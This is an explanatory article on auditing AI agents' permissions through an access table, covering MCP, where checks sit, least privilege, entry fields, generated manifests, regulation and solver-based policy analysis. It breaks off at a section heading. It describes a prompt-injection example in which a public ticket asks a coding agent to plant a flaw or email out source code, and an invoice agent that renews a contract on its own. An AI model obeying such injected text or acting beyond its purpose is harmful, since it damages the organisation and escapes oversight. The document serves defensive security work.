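# Auditing AI agent permissions with a permissions table

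## Agents, permissions and the access table

A permissions table records what each of an organisation's AI agents can read and do. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and credentials that chooses its own steps towards a task, such as answering a customer or compiling a weekly report. The table has one row per agent and one column per resource. A resource is anything an agent can read, change or act through, such as a database, a folder or a payment service. Each cell lists the operations the agent may perform on that resource. Computer scientists developed tables like this in the early 1970s for people and ordinary programs, and most of the theory also applies to agents.

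For example, a company might have four AI agents. Support answers customers' questions, Reporting compiles figures, Mailer writes to people outside the company, and Coder fixes bugs in the company's software.

| Agent | Customer database | Ticket queue | Shared folder | External email | Code repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | read | read, write | – | – | – |
| Reporting | read | – | read, write | – | – |
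| Mailer | – | – | read | send | – |
| Coder | – | read | – | – | read, propose changes |

A dash means no access. Coder can propose a change to the code, but someone else has to accept it. Members of the public can add tickets to the queue but cannot read it.

### What happens in a tool call

A language model produces text, and text alone opens no database. The model "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page of the AI company's developer documentation. Other software does the running. When Support looks up a customer's order, the sequence goes roughly like this:

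1. The harness, which is the software that connects the model to its instructions, tools and execution environment, sends the model the customer's message and a list of tools. Each tool comes with a name, a description and the arguments it expects.
2. The model replies with a structured request: the name of the lookup tool, and the customer's email address as the argument.
3. The harness runs the code behind that tool, which connects to the database with a credential (a password, key or token).
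4. The database checks the credential and either returns the record or refuses.
5. The harness adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or hits a limit.

So the model proposes, the harness executes, and the resource accepts or refuses. The model need never see the credential.

Auditors can easily miss tool calls that run on Anthropic's own servers, which include web search, page fetching and some code execution. Anthropic often runs these tools for several rounds and usually reports the calls to the customer's application only afterwards, so a check in the customer's own harness comes too late.

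Many harnesses reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets agents discover and call tools offered by other software. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes a host application that contains the model and runs a separate client for each server it connects to. Each client requests its server's list of tools, then calls one by name. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits in July 2026. Downloads overstate the number of deployments because automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly, but the standard is clearly very widely used.

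The Model Context Protocol (MCP) defines how requests travel but leaves most decisions about who may do what to the people who build the components, so an auditor can infer almost nothing about an agent's permissions from its use of MCP. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to implement access controls, lets a server show each caller only the tools that the caller is authorized to use, and recommends that a human always be able to deny a call. Yet the MCP specification makes its own authorization scheme optional, and servers that communicate over a local process connection are meant to take their credentials from the surrounding environment. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* reports, citing the specification, that the protocol cannot itself enforce consent or tool safety.

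### Where a permission can sit

Suppose the company wants Support to read the customer database but never change it. The company could write that in Support's instructions, have the harness offer a lookup tool but no editing tool, or give Support a read-only database account.

These controls differ greatly in strength. As Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, written guidance works only through the model, and later text can override it. Leaving out the editing tool blocks only calls that go through the harness's tool list. If the account behind the lookup tool can also write, so can anything else that obtains its credential, such as a shell command that finds the password in a configuration file. The read-only account prevents writes whichever route the request takes.

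Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, distinguish six places where software can check a call before it takes effect:

| Place of the check | What it can take into account | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Guard next to the model | Tool name and arguments | Misses calls that take another route |
| Harness | The task, the current step, earlier calls | Works only within one framework |
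| Wrapper around a tool | That tool's arguments | Blind to hidden side effects |
| Tool server or gateway | Endpoint, object, contents of the token | May lack the task, and the text that prompted the call |
| Sandbox or operating system | Files, network, processes | No grasp of what the application is for |
| The resource itself | Resource and operation | Often knows only who holds the credential |

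The closer a check in the table is to the resource, the more power it has to enforce limits, but the less information it has about the task. Surapani and colleagues conclude that organisations should layer the checks, which seems right, though it makes the auditor's job harder. The "read" entry for Support and the customer database, for example, summarises settings in several systems that different people maintain, so the running agent may be able to do more or less than the entry indicates.

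A check also has to be separate from what it checks. Pirch and colleagues examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that people run on their own machines, and three similar systems. In all four, the code controlling access to files ran at the same privilege level as the code processing incoming text, so an attacker who subverts the text-processing code is already past the access controls. They excluded managed coding agents because those have tighter boundaries, so the result does not describe agents in general.

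Surapani and colleagues distinguish authentication, authorization and access control, which people often confuse, because each fails in a different way. Authentication establishes who is making a request, as when the database confirms that the caller is Support. Authorization determines whether the caller may do what it requests. For example, the customer database should refuse Mailer's requests even after confirming its identity. Access control is the mechanism that expresses and enforces authorization rules.

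In an MCP deployment, separate organisations may each do part of this work. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, an authorization server issues a token that identifies the caller and the permissions granted to it. The tool server then checks that the token is valid and intended for that server, and applies its own local policy. Neither server's records are enough on their own to determine what Mailer can do.

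### The access matrix

The company's table is an instance of the access matrix, which Butler Lampson proposed in *Protection* (1971) as a common description for the many protection schemes then in use. His model has a set of objects to protect, such as files and terminals, and a set of "domains", the entities with access to them, which later writers mostly call subjects. The matrix *A* has a row for each subject and a column for each object, and the element *A*[*s*, *o*] is the set of rights that subject *s* has over object *o*. When *s* requests operation *r* on *o*, the system allows it only if *r* belongs to *A*[*s*, *o*].

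In the company's access table, *A*[Mailer, shared folder] = {read} and *A*[Mailer, customer database] is empty, so a request from Mailer to read the customer database fails.

All of this depends on the system identifying which subject makes each request. In Lampson's idealised system, each message carries the sender's number, which the system adds and the sender cannot change. If process 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9, the recipient gets 6389, 31, 45 and 9. Agents do not automatically have an identifier like this. If Support and Reporting log in to the database through one shared account, the database cannot tell them apart, so it gives both the same rights.

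Lampson thought it impractical to store the matrix whole, because most of it is empty. Even in the small example, 12 of the 20 cells are blank. There are two natural ways to cut it up:

- An **access control list** is one column, kept with the object. For the customer database it reads: Support, read; Reporting, read.
- A **capability list** is one row, kept with the subject. For Mailer it reads: shared folder, read; external email, send.

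(Lampson's text calls the capability list a column too. This looks like a slip, since he had labelled the rows by domain.)

How an organisation splits the matrix determines which questions are easy to answer. With access control lists, finding out who can read the customer database takes a single lookup, but finding out everything Mailer can access means checking the list for every resource the company has. Capability lists make the second question easy and the first one slow. Organisations that use agents tend to end up with a mixture, since databases and mail services keep their own lists while harnesses hold keys and tokens. A plain API key works much like a capability because anyone who holds it can use it. Surapani and colleagues note that the service receiving the key cannot distinguish the intended agent from a compromised one. Someone has to gather these lists, keys and tokens into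 one table before the organisation can answer either question reliably.

The usual starting point for deciding what should go in the matrix's cells is least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder stated this principle in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, writing that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the unintended ways privileged programs can interact. When somebody misuses a privilege, auditors have fewer programs to examine because fewer could have been responsible.

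Two of their other principles affect how to read the table. The first is that access should require explicit permission and be refused by default. A mistake in such a system tends to block legitimate work, so somebody complains and the fault is found, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through, and nobody may notice. This is why a blank cell should be treated as a "no". The second is that the system must check every access to every object. If any route to the customer database skips the check, the column for that database shows the intended access, which may differ from the actual access.

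### Seeing and doing

Seven of the table's eleven permitted operations are reads. The other four change something: Support writes tickets, Reporting writes to the shared folder, Mailer sends email and Coder proposes changes to code. It helps to separate reading from acting, because excessive reading exposes information, while excessive acting alters the company's records, spends its money or speaks in its name. Acting also includes payments, approvals and grants of access. Surapani and colleagues would have a person separately approve each external message, payment, deletion and permission change.

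Some organisations build the separation between read and write access into their systems. The Agentic AI Foundation gives the example of GitHub's setup for agent workflows, which runs its MCP server read-only and sends write operations through a separate job with its own permission controls. In such a system, a read cell in the permissions table corresponds to a read-only server, so an auditor can check the cell by inspecting that server.

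Other tools are harder to classify as read or write. One of the sample tools in the MCP specification takes a database query as its argument and executes it. It might fetch a row or delete a table, depending on the query and the account it runs under. A gateway that approves calls by tool name, which the July 2026 version of MCP makes easy, would treat both calls alike. Tools can carry annotations describing their behaviour, but the specification requires clients to distrust them unless the server is trusted. Even fetching a web page can send data to whoever runs the site, because the requested address can contain that data. The table's cells therefore have to list operations on the resource rather than tool names.

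The right to grant access deserves particular suspicion because using it changes the table itself. Lampson put this right in the matrix like any other. A subject with the "owner" right over a file can add rights to that file in anyone's row, and a "copy flag" on a right lets its holder pass that right on. He wanted the flag so that an undebugged program could not give away access at will, and people now have a similar worry about agents. None of the four agents in the example can grant access. If Support could, its row would no longer show everything it might eventually be able to do.

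### Why agents make the old record more pressing

Lampson observed in 1971 that the reasons for protecting users from one another apply just as strongly to programs, and companies have long given automated programs their own accounts. Surapani and colleagues say that none of the security principles in their review is new. Agents differ from earlier programs in how they use the permissions they hold.

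A conventional service account runs a stable program against resources that someone chose in advance. An auditor can read the program and confirm that it never deletes records, even if the account has permission to. An agent, by contrast, picks its tools at run time. Pirch and colleagues note that the same written skill (a set of instructions an agent loads for a type of task) can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the surrounding text. The agent might therefore use any permission in its row. This makes least privilege more important but also harder to achieve, because developers who cannot predict which tools a task will need are tempted to supply all of them.

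Agents also work fast, and a single request can set off a string of tool calls before anyone looks at the output. This makes it hard to follow MCP's recommendation that a human be able to refuse each call. An agent can use a wrong permission hundreds of times in an afternoon, while a clerk might use it once and perhaps ask a colleague first.

The third difference is that agents read text from strangers and may act on it. Prompt injection is text in something an agent reads, such as an email, web page, document or ticket, that causes the agent to follow instructions from someone with no right to give them. All four systems that Pirch and colleagues studied placed trusted and untrusted text in the same context, which is the text the model uses to work out its next step. Training can make models less likely to obey injected instructions. Surapani and colleagues credit it with measurable gains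 but would still put the authoritative check outside the model. That seems the safer approach for anyone filling in a permissions table.

In the example, anyone on the internet can write a ticket, and both Support and Coder read the queue. An attacker could write a ticket asking Coder to slip a flaw into the company's login code, or to email the source code to a stranger. The table allows Coder to propose changes, so Coder could carry out the first request, and whoever reviews the proposal would have to catch the flaw. Coder's entry for external email is blank, so if the systems enforce the table, the second request will fail however persuasive the ticket is.

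## What an auditor must be able to establish, and what each entry must record

An organisation's agent permissions are auditable if someone outside the deployment can establish from records and settings which agents exist, what each may do, who granted each permission, why they granted it, and whether the grant still holds. This person might be an internal auditor, a regulator's examiner or a security engineer who joined last month. If the only way to find out why Mailer may send email is to ask the developer who set it up, the permission is not auditable, even if the developer had a good reason.

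The company's table is a poor record by this test. It lists the operations each agent may perform, but not who let Support read the customer database, why, or whether anyone would still approve it. It also cannot prove that the company has only four agents. Surapani and colleagues call a workflow a "shadow agent" if it can call tools but nobody has registered it or is responsible for it. Such an agent often runs on an employee's own login or a shared key, so the database's records show only that login or key. To find it, the auditor has to start from the list of accounts and keys and identify the software that uses each one.

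A permission can be auditable and still be bad. Suppose the record shows that the head of marketing gave Mailer access to payroll data to personalise a newsletter. The auditor can answer every question about that permission and also see that someone should remove it.

### What could happen and what did happen

A permissions table records what an agent could do, and a log records what it did. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, describe a deployment in which either record alone would have left out something important. They used agents to automate identity checks for an American consumer credit product. An orchestrating agent called tools that fetched credit bureau data, verified documents, looked up the lender's policies and ran checks on bank transfers. Roughly four in five cases finished the same day, compared with the two or three days the old process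 had typically taken.

The lender's access system had no way to limit a credential to one agent's task, so the tools ran under service accounts with far wider permissions than any single case needed. The access review produced an adverse finding because no job justified the extra permissions, even though nobody had abused them. A log could not have revealed the problem, because a well-behaved agent produces the same log whether its account permits only the actions it took or would also let it empty the database.

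A permissions table would not have revealed the error that occurred when the compliance team dropped an extra verification step for applicants above a certain credit score. The new policy document was still waiting for human sign-off, so the agent kept reading the old one and put applicants through a step they no longer needed. Internal auditors found the error, which the agent's own monitoring had not detected. The agent's entry in a permissions table would have been correct throughout, because the agent had permission to read the policy store and did so. Identifying the affected applicants requires a log of the policy version used for each decision. As part of the fix, the system began recording each policy document's identifier, version and retrieval time.

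This account comes from the builders, and the audit records behind it are confidential. Still, neither problem is unusual, and both could easily occur outside finance.

The two records are most useful together. Guda and colleagues write the basic comparison as a condition on every tool call *e* in a case:

cap(*e*) ∈ Allowed(role(*e*), workflow(*e*))

Here cap(*e*) is the capability the agent used, taken from the log, and Allowed(…) is the set of capabilities that the agent's role and workflow permit, taken from the table. If the condition fails, the agent did something it had no permission to do. But if the table permits more capabilities than the agent needs, any use of the extra ones will pass. Guda and colleagues prove that their checking procedure certifies a case exactly when the case meets all their conditions, but the proof assumes that the roles are set up correctly and that no tool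 call bypasses the logged route.

Let *G* be the operations an agent has permission to perform, *U* the ones it has used and *N* the ones its work requires. The condition above tests whether *U* lies inside *G*, whereas the lender's audit found that *G* contained operations outside *N*. An auditor can calculate which permissions have gone unused and investigate them, but some may still be needed. Reporting, for example, may need a permission only once a year, for the annual accounts. To decide whether a permission belongs in *N*, the auditor needs to know what the agent is for, so the record has to include a purpose.

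The log and the table also need shared identifiers. The lender's first version logged tool calls without case numbers, so an auditor could not reliably trace a rejected applicant's case back to the documents and checks behind the decision. Fixing this meant changing and retesting every tool's interface. Microsoft describes a similar gap in its security guidance on agents. After an incident, the investigation may stall even with every log available, because the logs show the tool call but not who authorised it, under what role, or whether it fell within the intended scope.

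### The fields of an entry

Each of the auditor's questions requires certain fields. To establish which agents exist, the auditor needs a unique identity for each agent and the name of an owner who is responsible for it. To show what the agent may do, an entry must record the resource, the operation, any limits on the arguments, any approval the operation requires, and whose authority the agent uses. The entry must also record who granted the permission, why they granted it, and when it expires, which helps the auditor determine whether the permission still holds.

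In the company's table, the cell for Mailer and external email contains the single word "send". Filled in completely, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Entry number | P-014 |
| Agent identity | "mailer-prod", an account that no other agent or person uses |
| Accountable owner | The purchasing manager |
| Purpose | Send suppliers the weekly delivery schedule that Reporting leaves in the shared folder |
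| Authority used | The company's, through Mailer's own account; never an employee's mailbox |
| Resource | The "schedules" mailbox on the company's mail server |
| Operation | Send; no reading, forwarding or deleting |
| Limits on arguments | Only addresses on the supplier list; one attachment, from the schedules subfolder; at most 60 messages a week |
| Approval required | None within those limits; the purchasing manager approves each new address on the list |
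| Expiry | 31 March 2027, or the opening of the supplier website if that comes first |
| Source of the grant | Access request 2291, which the head of security signed on 14 September 2026; a mail-server rule enforces it |

The **purpose** must be narrow enough to rule some actions out. "Supplier communications" would justify almost any email. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an agent that processes invoices, notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that invoices can keep moving. The vendor and amount may both be within the agent's limits, so an auditor could not object to the payment on those grounds alone, but renewing means entering into a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do.

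**Whose authority** the agent uses is easy to leave out of an entry, because the agent works whether or not it is recorded. Microsoft finds that teams often cannot say whether an agent acts under its own identity, a user's, or a mixture. If Mailer sent from the purchasing manager's mailbox, its access would change whenever hers did, and suppliers' replies to Mailer would be hard to tell apart from her other email.

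**Limits on arguments** often can't be expressed in the credential itself. Many services issue tokens with "scopes", short labels for what the holder may do. Surapani and colleagues point out that a scope such as "email.send" doesn't specify the permitted recipients or the task. In this case, a rule on the mail server restricts Mailer to the supplier list, and the entry should identify that rule. Otherwise the auditor has to assume that the limit is enforced.

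**Approval** covers only the operation it is attached to. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies, with a person approving each reply before it is sent. The approval controls the sending, but the agent has already read the sensitive records by then and might disclose them another way. OpenAI also suggests working out an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most consequential thing it can bring about before someone else has to make a decision. For Mailer, through this cell, that effect is 60 wrong or embarrassing emails a week to suppliers, each with an attachment from one subfolder. An auditor can work this out from the operation, limits and approval fields without knowing anything about the model.

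An **expiry** date works only if a system enforces it. Microsoft warns that temporary access with no mechanism to end it becomes permanent in practice. It recommends putting the time limit on the permission and keeping the agent's identity stable, which also lets an auditor follow one agent through several years of logs.

Some facts apply to the agent's whole row. Surapani and colleagues would register the model, the agent's memory stores, the sources it retrieves text from and whether it may create other agents. They also distinguish between registered, active, suspended and retired agents. A retired agent keeps its record, so someone reading last year's logs can still find out what "mailer-prod" was.

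### Existing formats

No format in the sources covers all of these fields. Formats written for security managers cover owners and reasons well, while those written for software cover exact limits well.

OpenAI recommends keeping an inventory of every pilot and production agent, with each agent's accountable owner and business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. The guide has a separate list of evidence to log, which includes the person on whose behalf the agent acts, the agent's identity, the task, the tool action and its destination, any approvals, and the result. OpenAI also recommends a register of approved tools and integrations, with each one's owner, its expected effect, and the deployments that may use it.

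Microsoft wants each agent to have its own account, a named owner, an explicit purpose and a "tools manifest" (a list of approved tools fixed in advance). It would limit permissions by all three of resource (such as one workspace), data (such as documents with a certain sensitivity label) and operation (such as read or export). The guidance does not specify a file format, so two companies could follow it and produce tables in incompatible formats.

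In *SkillGuard*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed a format for agent skills, which may contain scripts as well as instructions. Each skill comes with a manifest listing the permissions it may need. Each permission names a capability, states whether the system should allow it, deny it or ask the user, and can carry constraints, such as a permitted folder or forbidden command patterns. While the agent runs, the system also tracks each permission's source (a default setting, a named skill or a user's approval) and can record when the permission began and when it ends. The source matters to an auditor because it determines whether to ask an administrator, the skill's author or the user.

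*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simpler manifest for MCP servers, with a short English description and a list of general capabilities, such as reading files or making outgoing network connections. The user approves the specific folders and web addresses when the server starts.

| Format | One record for each | Strong on | Missing or left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's inventory | Agent deployment | Owner, purpose, systems and data within reach | Source of the grant, expiry, limits on arguments |
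| Microsoft's guidance | Agent account | Owner, purpose, limits by resource, data and operation | File format |
| Pan and colleagues' skill manifest | Skill | Constraints, need for approval, source, expiry | Accountable owner, business purpose |
| Bühler and colleagues' server manifest | MCP server | Capabilities in a fixed vocabulary | Owner, purpose of the grant, expiry |

A company will probably have to combine them. A row for Coder could record the owner and purpose and point to the manifests of the skills and servers Coder uses. The auditor would still have to check whether the running software keeps to those manifests.

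The table could also have one row per workflow instead of one per agent. This suits an agent that may delete records in one job but only read them in another. However, finding everything one agent can do takes longer, and the separate rows are accurate only if the agent uses a different account for each job. With a single account, the agent has the permissions of its most permissive row in every job.

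### Can software fill in the manifests?

Writing manifests by hand is slow, so Bühler and colleagues tested whether language models could write them for 296 of the most popular MCP servers. For each server, a smaller model read the code and documentation and wrote five draft manifests, which a larger model merged into a final version. This cost $99.25, including a second run with a different vocabulary.

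To check the generated manifests, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. Each wrote 24 in about eight hours, or 20 minutes per server. Each manifest had a yes-or-no entry for each of 17 possible capabilities, for a total of 816 entries. The generated manifests matched the handwritten ones on 787 entries, or 96%, and 28 of the 48 manifests matched exactly. Of the rest, 14 differed on one capability, and the worst differed on four.

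The 96% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the 816 correct answers are "no". A typical server needs only three or four capabilities, so a program that answered "no" every time would probably have matched around four-fifths of the entries. An auditor has to decide whether to sign off on a server as a whole, so the share of manifests that were entirely right (58%) is more useful. Each manifest also had only one human author, so some of the disagreements could be human mistakes.

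The kind of error also matters. Bühler and colleagues count 23 capabilities missing from the generated manifests and 6 wrongly included. An omission soon becomes apparent if a system enforces the manifest, but someone who only reads the manifest can't tell the omission from a true "no access". The reported precision of 0.94 and recall of 0.96 seem inconsistent with these counts, because omissions lower recall and wrong additions lower precision, so recall should be the lower of the two. Averaging server by server might explain the mismatch, but there is still some doubt about which kind of error was more common.

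The researchers also sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers, and about three-quarters never replied. Seventeen accepted the manifest, four rejected it and four were still discussing it, so the 80.9% accuracy in the paper's abstract is based on 21 verdicts. One of the dissatisfied developers said that the server only called web services and did not need to read files. On this evidence, generated manifests make good first drafts, but a person who knows the server should correct them before anyone relies on them.

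### How much detail to record

Support and Reporting both have "read" in the customer database column. Support needs one customer's order at a time, while Reporting needs totals across all customers. The cells don't show this difference, which would matter a great deal if an attacker took control of Support.

Surapani and colleagues apply least privilege at five levels. For Support's access to the database, they might look like this:

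| Level | What it limits | Support and the customer database |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Which tools the agent can see | The order lookup tool, with no export tool |
| Invocation | Whether the current step needs the tool | Only while Support is answering an open ticket |
| Argument | The record, recipient, path or amount | Only the email address that sent the ticket |
| Returned data | How much of the result reaches the model | Order status and delivery date, without card details or home address |
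| Delegation | What a helper agent receives | That one order, for that one ticket |

Each level of limit blocks different requests. Suppose a customer writes a ticket asking for her neighbour's order history. The support agent has the lookup tool and an open ticket, so the limits on tools and invocations allow the request, and only the argument limit blocks it. If she asks for the card number on her own account, the argument is allowed, so only the limit on returned data can withhold the number. A table that lists only tool names would not show whether the company had either safeguard.

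Recording everything would make the table long. The example table has eleven permitted operations for four agents, so five levels for each operation would make 55 limits. Fifty similar agents would need nearly 700. Somebody has to write these limits, keep them correct and read them, and could easily overlook the one dangerous entry.

Severity labels are of limited help in deciding which entries to review first. Pan and colleagues sort permissions over 21 kinds of protected object into levels called normal, dangerous, system and redact. When they applied the scheme to skills from a public marketplace, about three-quarters of the permissions they classified were dangerous or system, so a reviewer who started with those two levels would still have to read most of the list.

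The researchers examined 1,260 skills, and the vocabulary's 21 kinds of resource covered 1,407 of the 1,408 mentions of a resource. However, they left out 476 of the skills, which contained no explicit instruction to act on a resource. An agent following a vague skill will still open files and call services, so the near-perfect coverage applies to what skill authors wrote down, which may be less than what agents do.

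Some capabilities are too broad to review under any label. The clearest case is permission to run shell commands, since one command can read files, install software and contact a website. Bühler and colleagues had this problem when they repeated their test with Android's permission vocabulary. For servers that control a connected phone by running commands, the generator listed permissions such as reading text messages. The correct entry was permission to run commands, but that gives a reviewer little idea of the consequences. Pan and colleagues address the problem at run time by having a small helper agent work out which narrower capabilities a command needs, and the system checks each one before the command runs. In a permissions table, it is safest to read "run commands" as everything that the account and its surroundings permit.

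The best compromise is probably a short table with more detail behind selected cells. A cell needs more detail when it covers actions that the company would treat differently. In OpenAI's example of a ticketing service, searching tickets, changing records, sending messages outside the company and administering the service carry different risks. OpenAI says that changes to live systems, movements of sensitive data, and significant financial or external actions in particular need explicit limits. Mailer's access to a folder that contains only published schedules can stay as "read", but its permission to send email should have the full entry.

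An entry should record a limit only if some system or person enforces it. An argument limit that exists only in the table makes the agent look safer than it is. One developer who replied to Bühler and colleagues objected to giving a server general access to environment variables, the settings in which programs often keep their keys. The developer wanted the manifest to name the exact variables. This detail was useful because the enforcement software could restrict the server to those variables.

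### What standards and regulators ask for

Few rules have been written for agents so far, but older rules about access already apply to them. In the lender's case, an ordinary access review led to a finding of excess access. Guda and colleagues cite SOC 2, a common audit of service providers' controls, which requires evidence of such reviews, and an American data-protection rule for financial companies. The review process was designed on the assumption that every account belonged to an employee with a job description. An agent's account had no job description, so nobody could justify its access. A purpose and an owner in the permissions table would have given reviewers something to check the account against, although they might still have found the same excess.

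Lenders in the United States also have to give rejected applicants reasons that accurately describe the factors they considered. This requires a log that can be traced from the applicant to the decision, and a permissions table cannot replace it. Regulators have said less about agents specifically. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators revised their guidance on managing model risk. They excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and left it to each bank's general risk management. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, first treated agents as a separate category in its 2026 report. It raises the need for guardrails on agents' actions and holds firms responsible for decisions that generative AI influences.

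The EU AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. Guda and colleagues pick out these duties:

- Providers must build the system so that it automatically records events (Article 12).
- Providers must design it so that people can effectively oversee it and stop it, with stronger oversight for more autonomous systems (Article 14).
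- Deployers must take measures to ensure that they use the system according to its instructions, and must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it (Article 26).
- Deployers must keep the automatic logs for at least six months (also Article 26).

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring, but an amending regulation in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027.

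None of the four duties requires a deployer to keep a permissions table, but a table would help it show who oversees an agent and which actions need approval. Guda and colleagues go further, arguing that a deployer is in breach of Article 26 when an agent has access to tools beyond those its instructions cover, even if nothing has gone wrong. This is debatable because the article concerns how deployers use a system, and an agent that never uses its extra tools is arguably in proper use. But a deployer who leaves those tools in place would struggle to show that it took appropriate measures, so it is safer for companies to assume the stricter reading.

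The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on agents through its AI Agent Standards Initiative. According to the law firm Pillsbury, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation planned listening sessions on the obstacles to using agents in finance, health care and education, with applications to participate due by 20 March 2026. NIST's cybersecurity centre separately released a concept paper on identity and authorization for software and AI agents. A series of posts on the same subject followed. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argued in August that agents need a strong identity foundation, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) addressed design in October. Concept papers and blog posts contain no requirements that an auditor can test a company against. Until NIST issues firmer guidance, an auditor outside the regulated industries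 will mostly have to judge an agent's permissions by the company's own policy.

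## Questions that can be answered by calculation from the table

Once the company has filled in its table, an auditor can answer many questions about its agents without running them or reading their logs. The auditor can answer some by reading one row or column. For larger policies, the auditor needs a solver, a program that searches for requests the rules would allow. Questions about permissions that agents can pass on are harder still, and in the most general case no program can answer them.

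### Four queries on the example table

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What can Mailer do? | Read Mailer's row | Read the shared folder and send external email |
| Who can read the customer database? | Go down that column and keep every agent with "read" | Support and Reporting |
| Does any one agent hold both a sensitive read and an external send? | Look for an agent that appears in both groups: {Support, Reporting} and {Mailer} | None does |
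| Who may edit the table? | Read the column for the table itself | The example has no such column |

The third query tests separation of duty, the rule that no single principal should hold two powers that are dangerous together. The answer depends on what the company counts as sensitive. Mailer also reads the shared folder, so it fails the test if that folder holds confidential figures. The query checks one agent at a time, so it would miss customer data that Reporting copies into the folder for Mailer to read.

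To answer the fourth query, the company has to add a column for the table itself and rows for people. None of the four agents can grant access, but the head of security can, since she signed the request that lets Mailer send email. The answer also includes the administrators of the database and the mail server, who can change the settings that the table summarises whether or not they are allowed to edit the table.

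### Why real policies need more than lookup

Few large organisations store their permissions cell by cell. Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues (2005), in *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies*, observe that an explicit matrix becomes very cumbersome as an organisation grows, so administrators write rules that each stand for many cells. Several features of these rules make a cell hard to look up:

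- A wildcard, as in "Reporting may read shared/\*", covers files that don't exist yet.
- A group, as in "members of Operations may read the customer database", covers Mailer as soon as someone adds it to Operations, or to another group inside Operations.
- A condition, as in "Support may read an order while its ticket is open", gives different answers at different times.
- A deny rule, as in "no agent may read shared/payroll/\*", cancels permissions that other rules give.

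Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has two policy languages that combine allow and deny rules in the same way. A request succeeds if at least one allow rule matches it and no deny rule does. An auditor therefore has to consider every rule that might apply before filling in a cell.

Some AWS customers wrote programs that search a policy's text for suspicious patterns, such as a wildcard that opens a resource to the public. These programs can give wrong answers because they don't fully account for how the rules interact. Others tried to list every possible request and soon found that there were too many. Most development teams test a few cases, such as whether Alice can view a certain document, but AWS warns that this catches only the obvious problems.

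### From a policy to a formula

*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues) describes Zelkova, a tool AWS built to reason about all possible requests at once. Zelkova translates a policy into a logical formula and passes it to an SMT solver. An SMT solver takes a formula about text, numbers and yes-or-no values and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist.

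Here is how the method would work on a small policy for the company's shared folder:

1. Allow any agent to read shared/\*.
2. Deny Mailer permission to read shared/customers/\*.

The second rule is meant to keep customer lists away from Mailer, the agent that writes to outsiders. The names of these lists always end in "customers.csv". The auditor wants to know whether the policy would allow any request by Mailer to read a customer list.

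First, the request becomes three unknowns: the principal *p*, the action *a* and the resource *r*. Each rule then becomes a statement about them, with ∧ meaning "and":

*Allow*: *a* = read ∧ *r* begins with "shared/"

*Deny*: *p* = Mailer ∧ *a* = read ∧ *r* begins with "shared/customers/"

The allow rule puts no limit on *p* because it applies to any agent. The whole policy permits a request when the first statement is true and the second is false. With ¬ for "not", that is:

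*Policy*: *Allow* ∧ ¬*Deny*

The auditor's question becomes a statement of the same kind:

*Question*: *p* = Mailer ∧ *a* = read ∧ *r* ends with "customers.csv"

The solver now looks for values that make *Policy* ∧ *Question* true. The principal must be Mailer and the action must be "read", so only the file name is left to find. It must begin with "shared/" but not with "shared/customers/", and it must end with "customers.csv". One solution is "shared/customers.csv", a list that somebody saved one folder too high. So the answer is yes, and the company's policy has a gap.

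If the company changes the second rule to deny Mailer every file whose name ends in "customers.csv", the formula has no solution, because the file name would have to both end that way and not end that way. This shows that the rules block Mailer from every file with such a name, which no number of test cases could show. The auditor asked only about those names, however, so Mailer could still read a customer list called "clients.csv".

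Conditions add further statements to the formula, and they can be surprisingly easy to misread. Backes and colleagues give two versions of a policy for a message queue, both of which name one permitted source. Under the first version, a request has to state that source. The second uses an operator that checks the source only if the request states one:

source stated ⇒ source = "mytopic"

An "if … then" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so the second version lets anyone send messages to the queue by leaving out the source. Zelkova correctly reports that the second version is open to the world and the first is not. A human reviewer could easily miss the difference, which is a single prefix.

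The same method can compare whole policies. Policy *X* is no more permissive than policy *Y* if *X* ∧ ¬*Y* has no solution, meaning that *X* allows no request that *Y* denies. An auditor can write a company's limit as a policy and check the real policy against it. In one of Backes and colleagues' examples, a university lets everyone read a course folder but denies students the exam answers. "Everyone" includes the general public, so they can read the answers too. The policy would fail a check against a limit that allows reading only from the university's own network.

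Wildcards make these problems PSPACE-complete, so the worst case probably requires exponential time. Real policies are usually much easier. Zelkova answered 99% of a random sample of a million questions within 160 milliseconds. If the solver runs out of time or the policy contains something the tool can't handle, Zelkova returns "unknown", which an auditor should never record as a pass.

*Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a talk by practitioners who built a simplified version of Zelkova, argues that Zelkova's formal guarantees are probably unnecessary for AWS policies. That may be right for short policies without unusual conditions, and a solver would certainly be excessive for a table with 20 cells. But the message queue example suggests that the guarantees become useful well before a policy gets long.

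### A language designed for analysis

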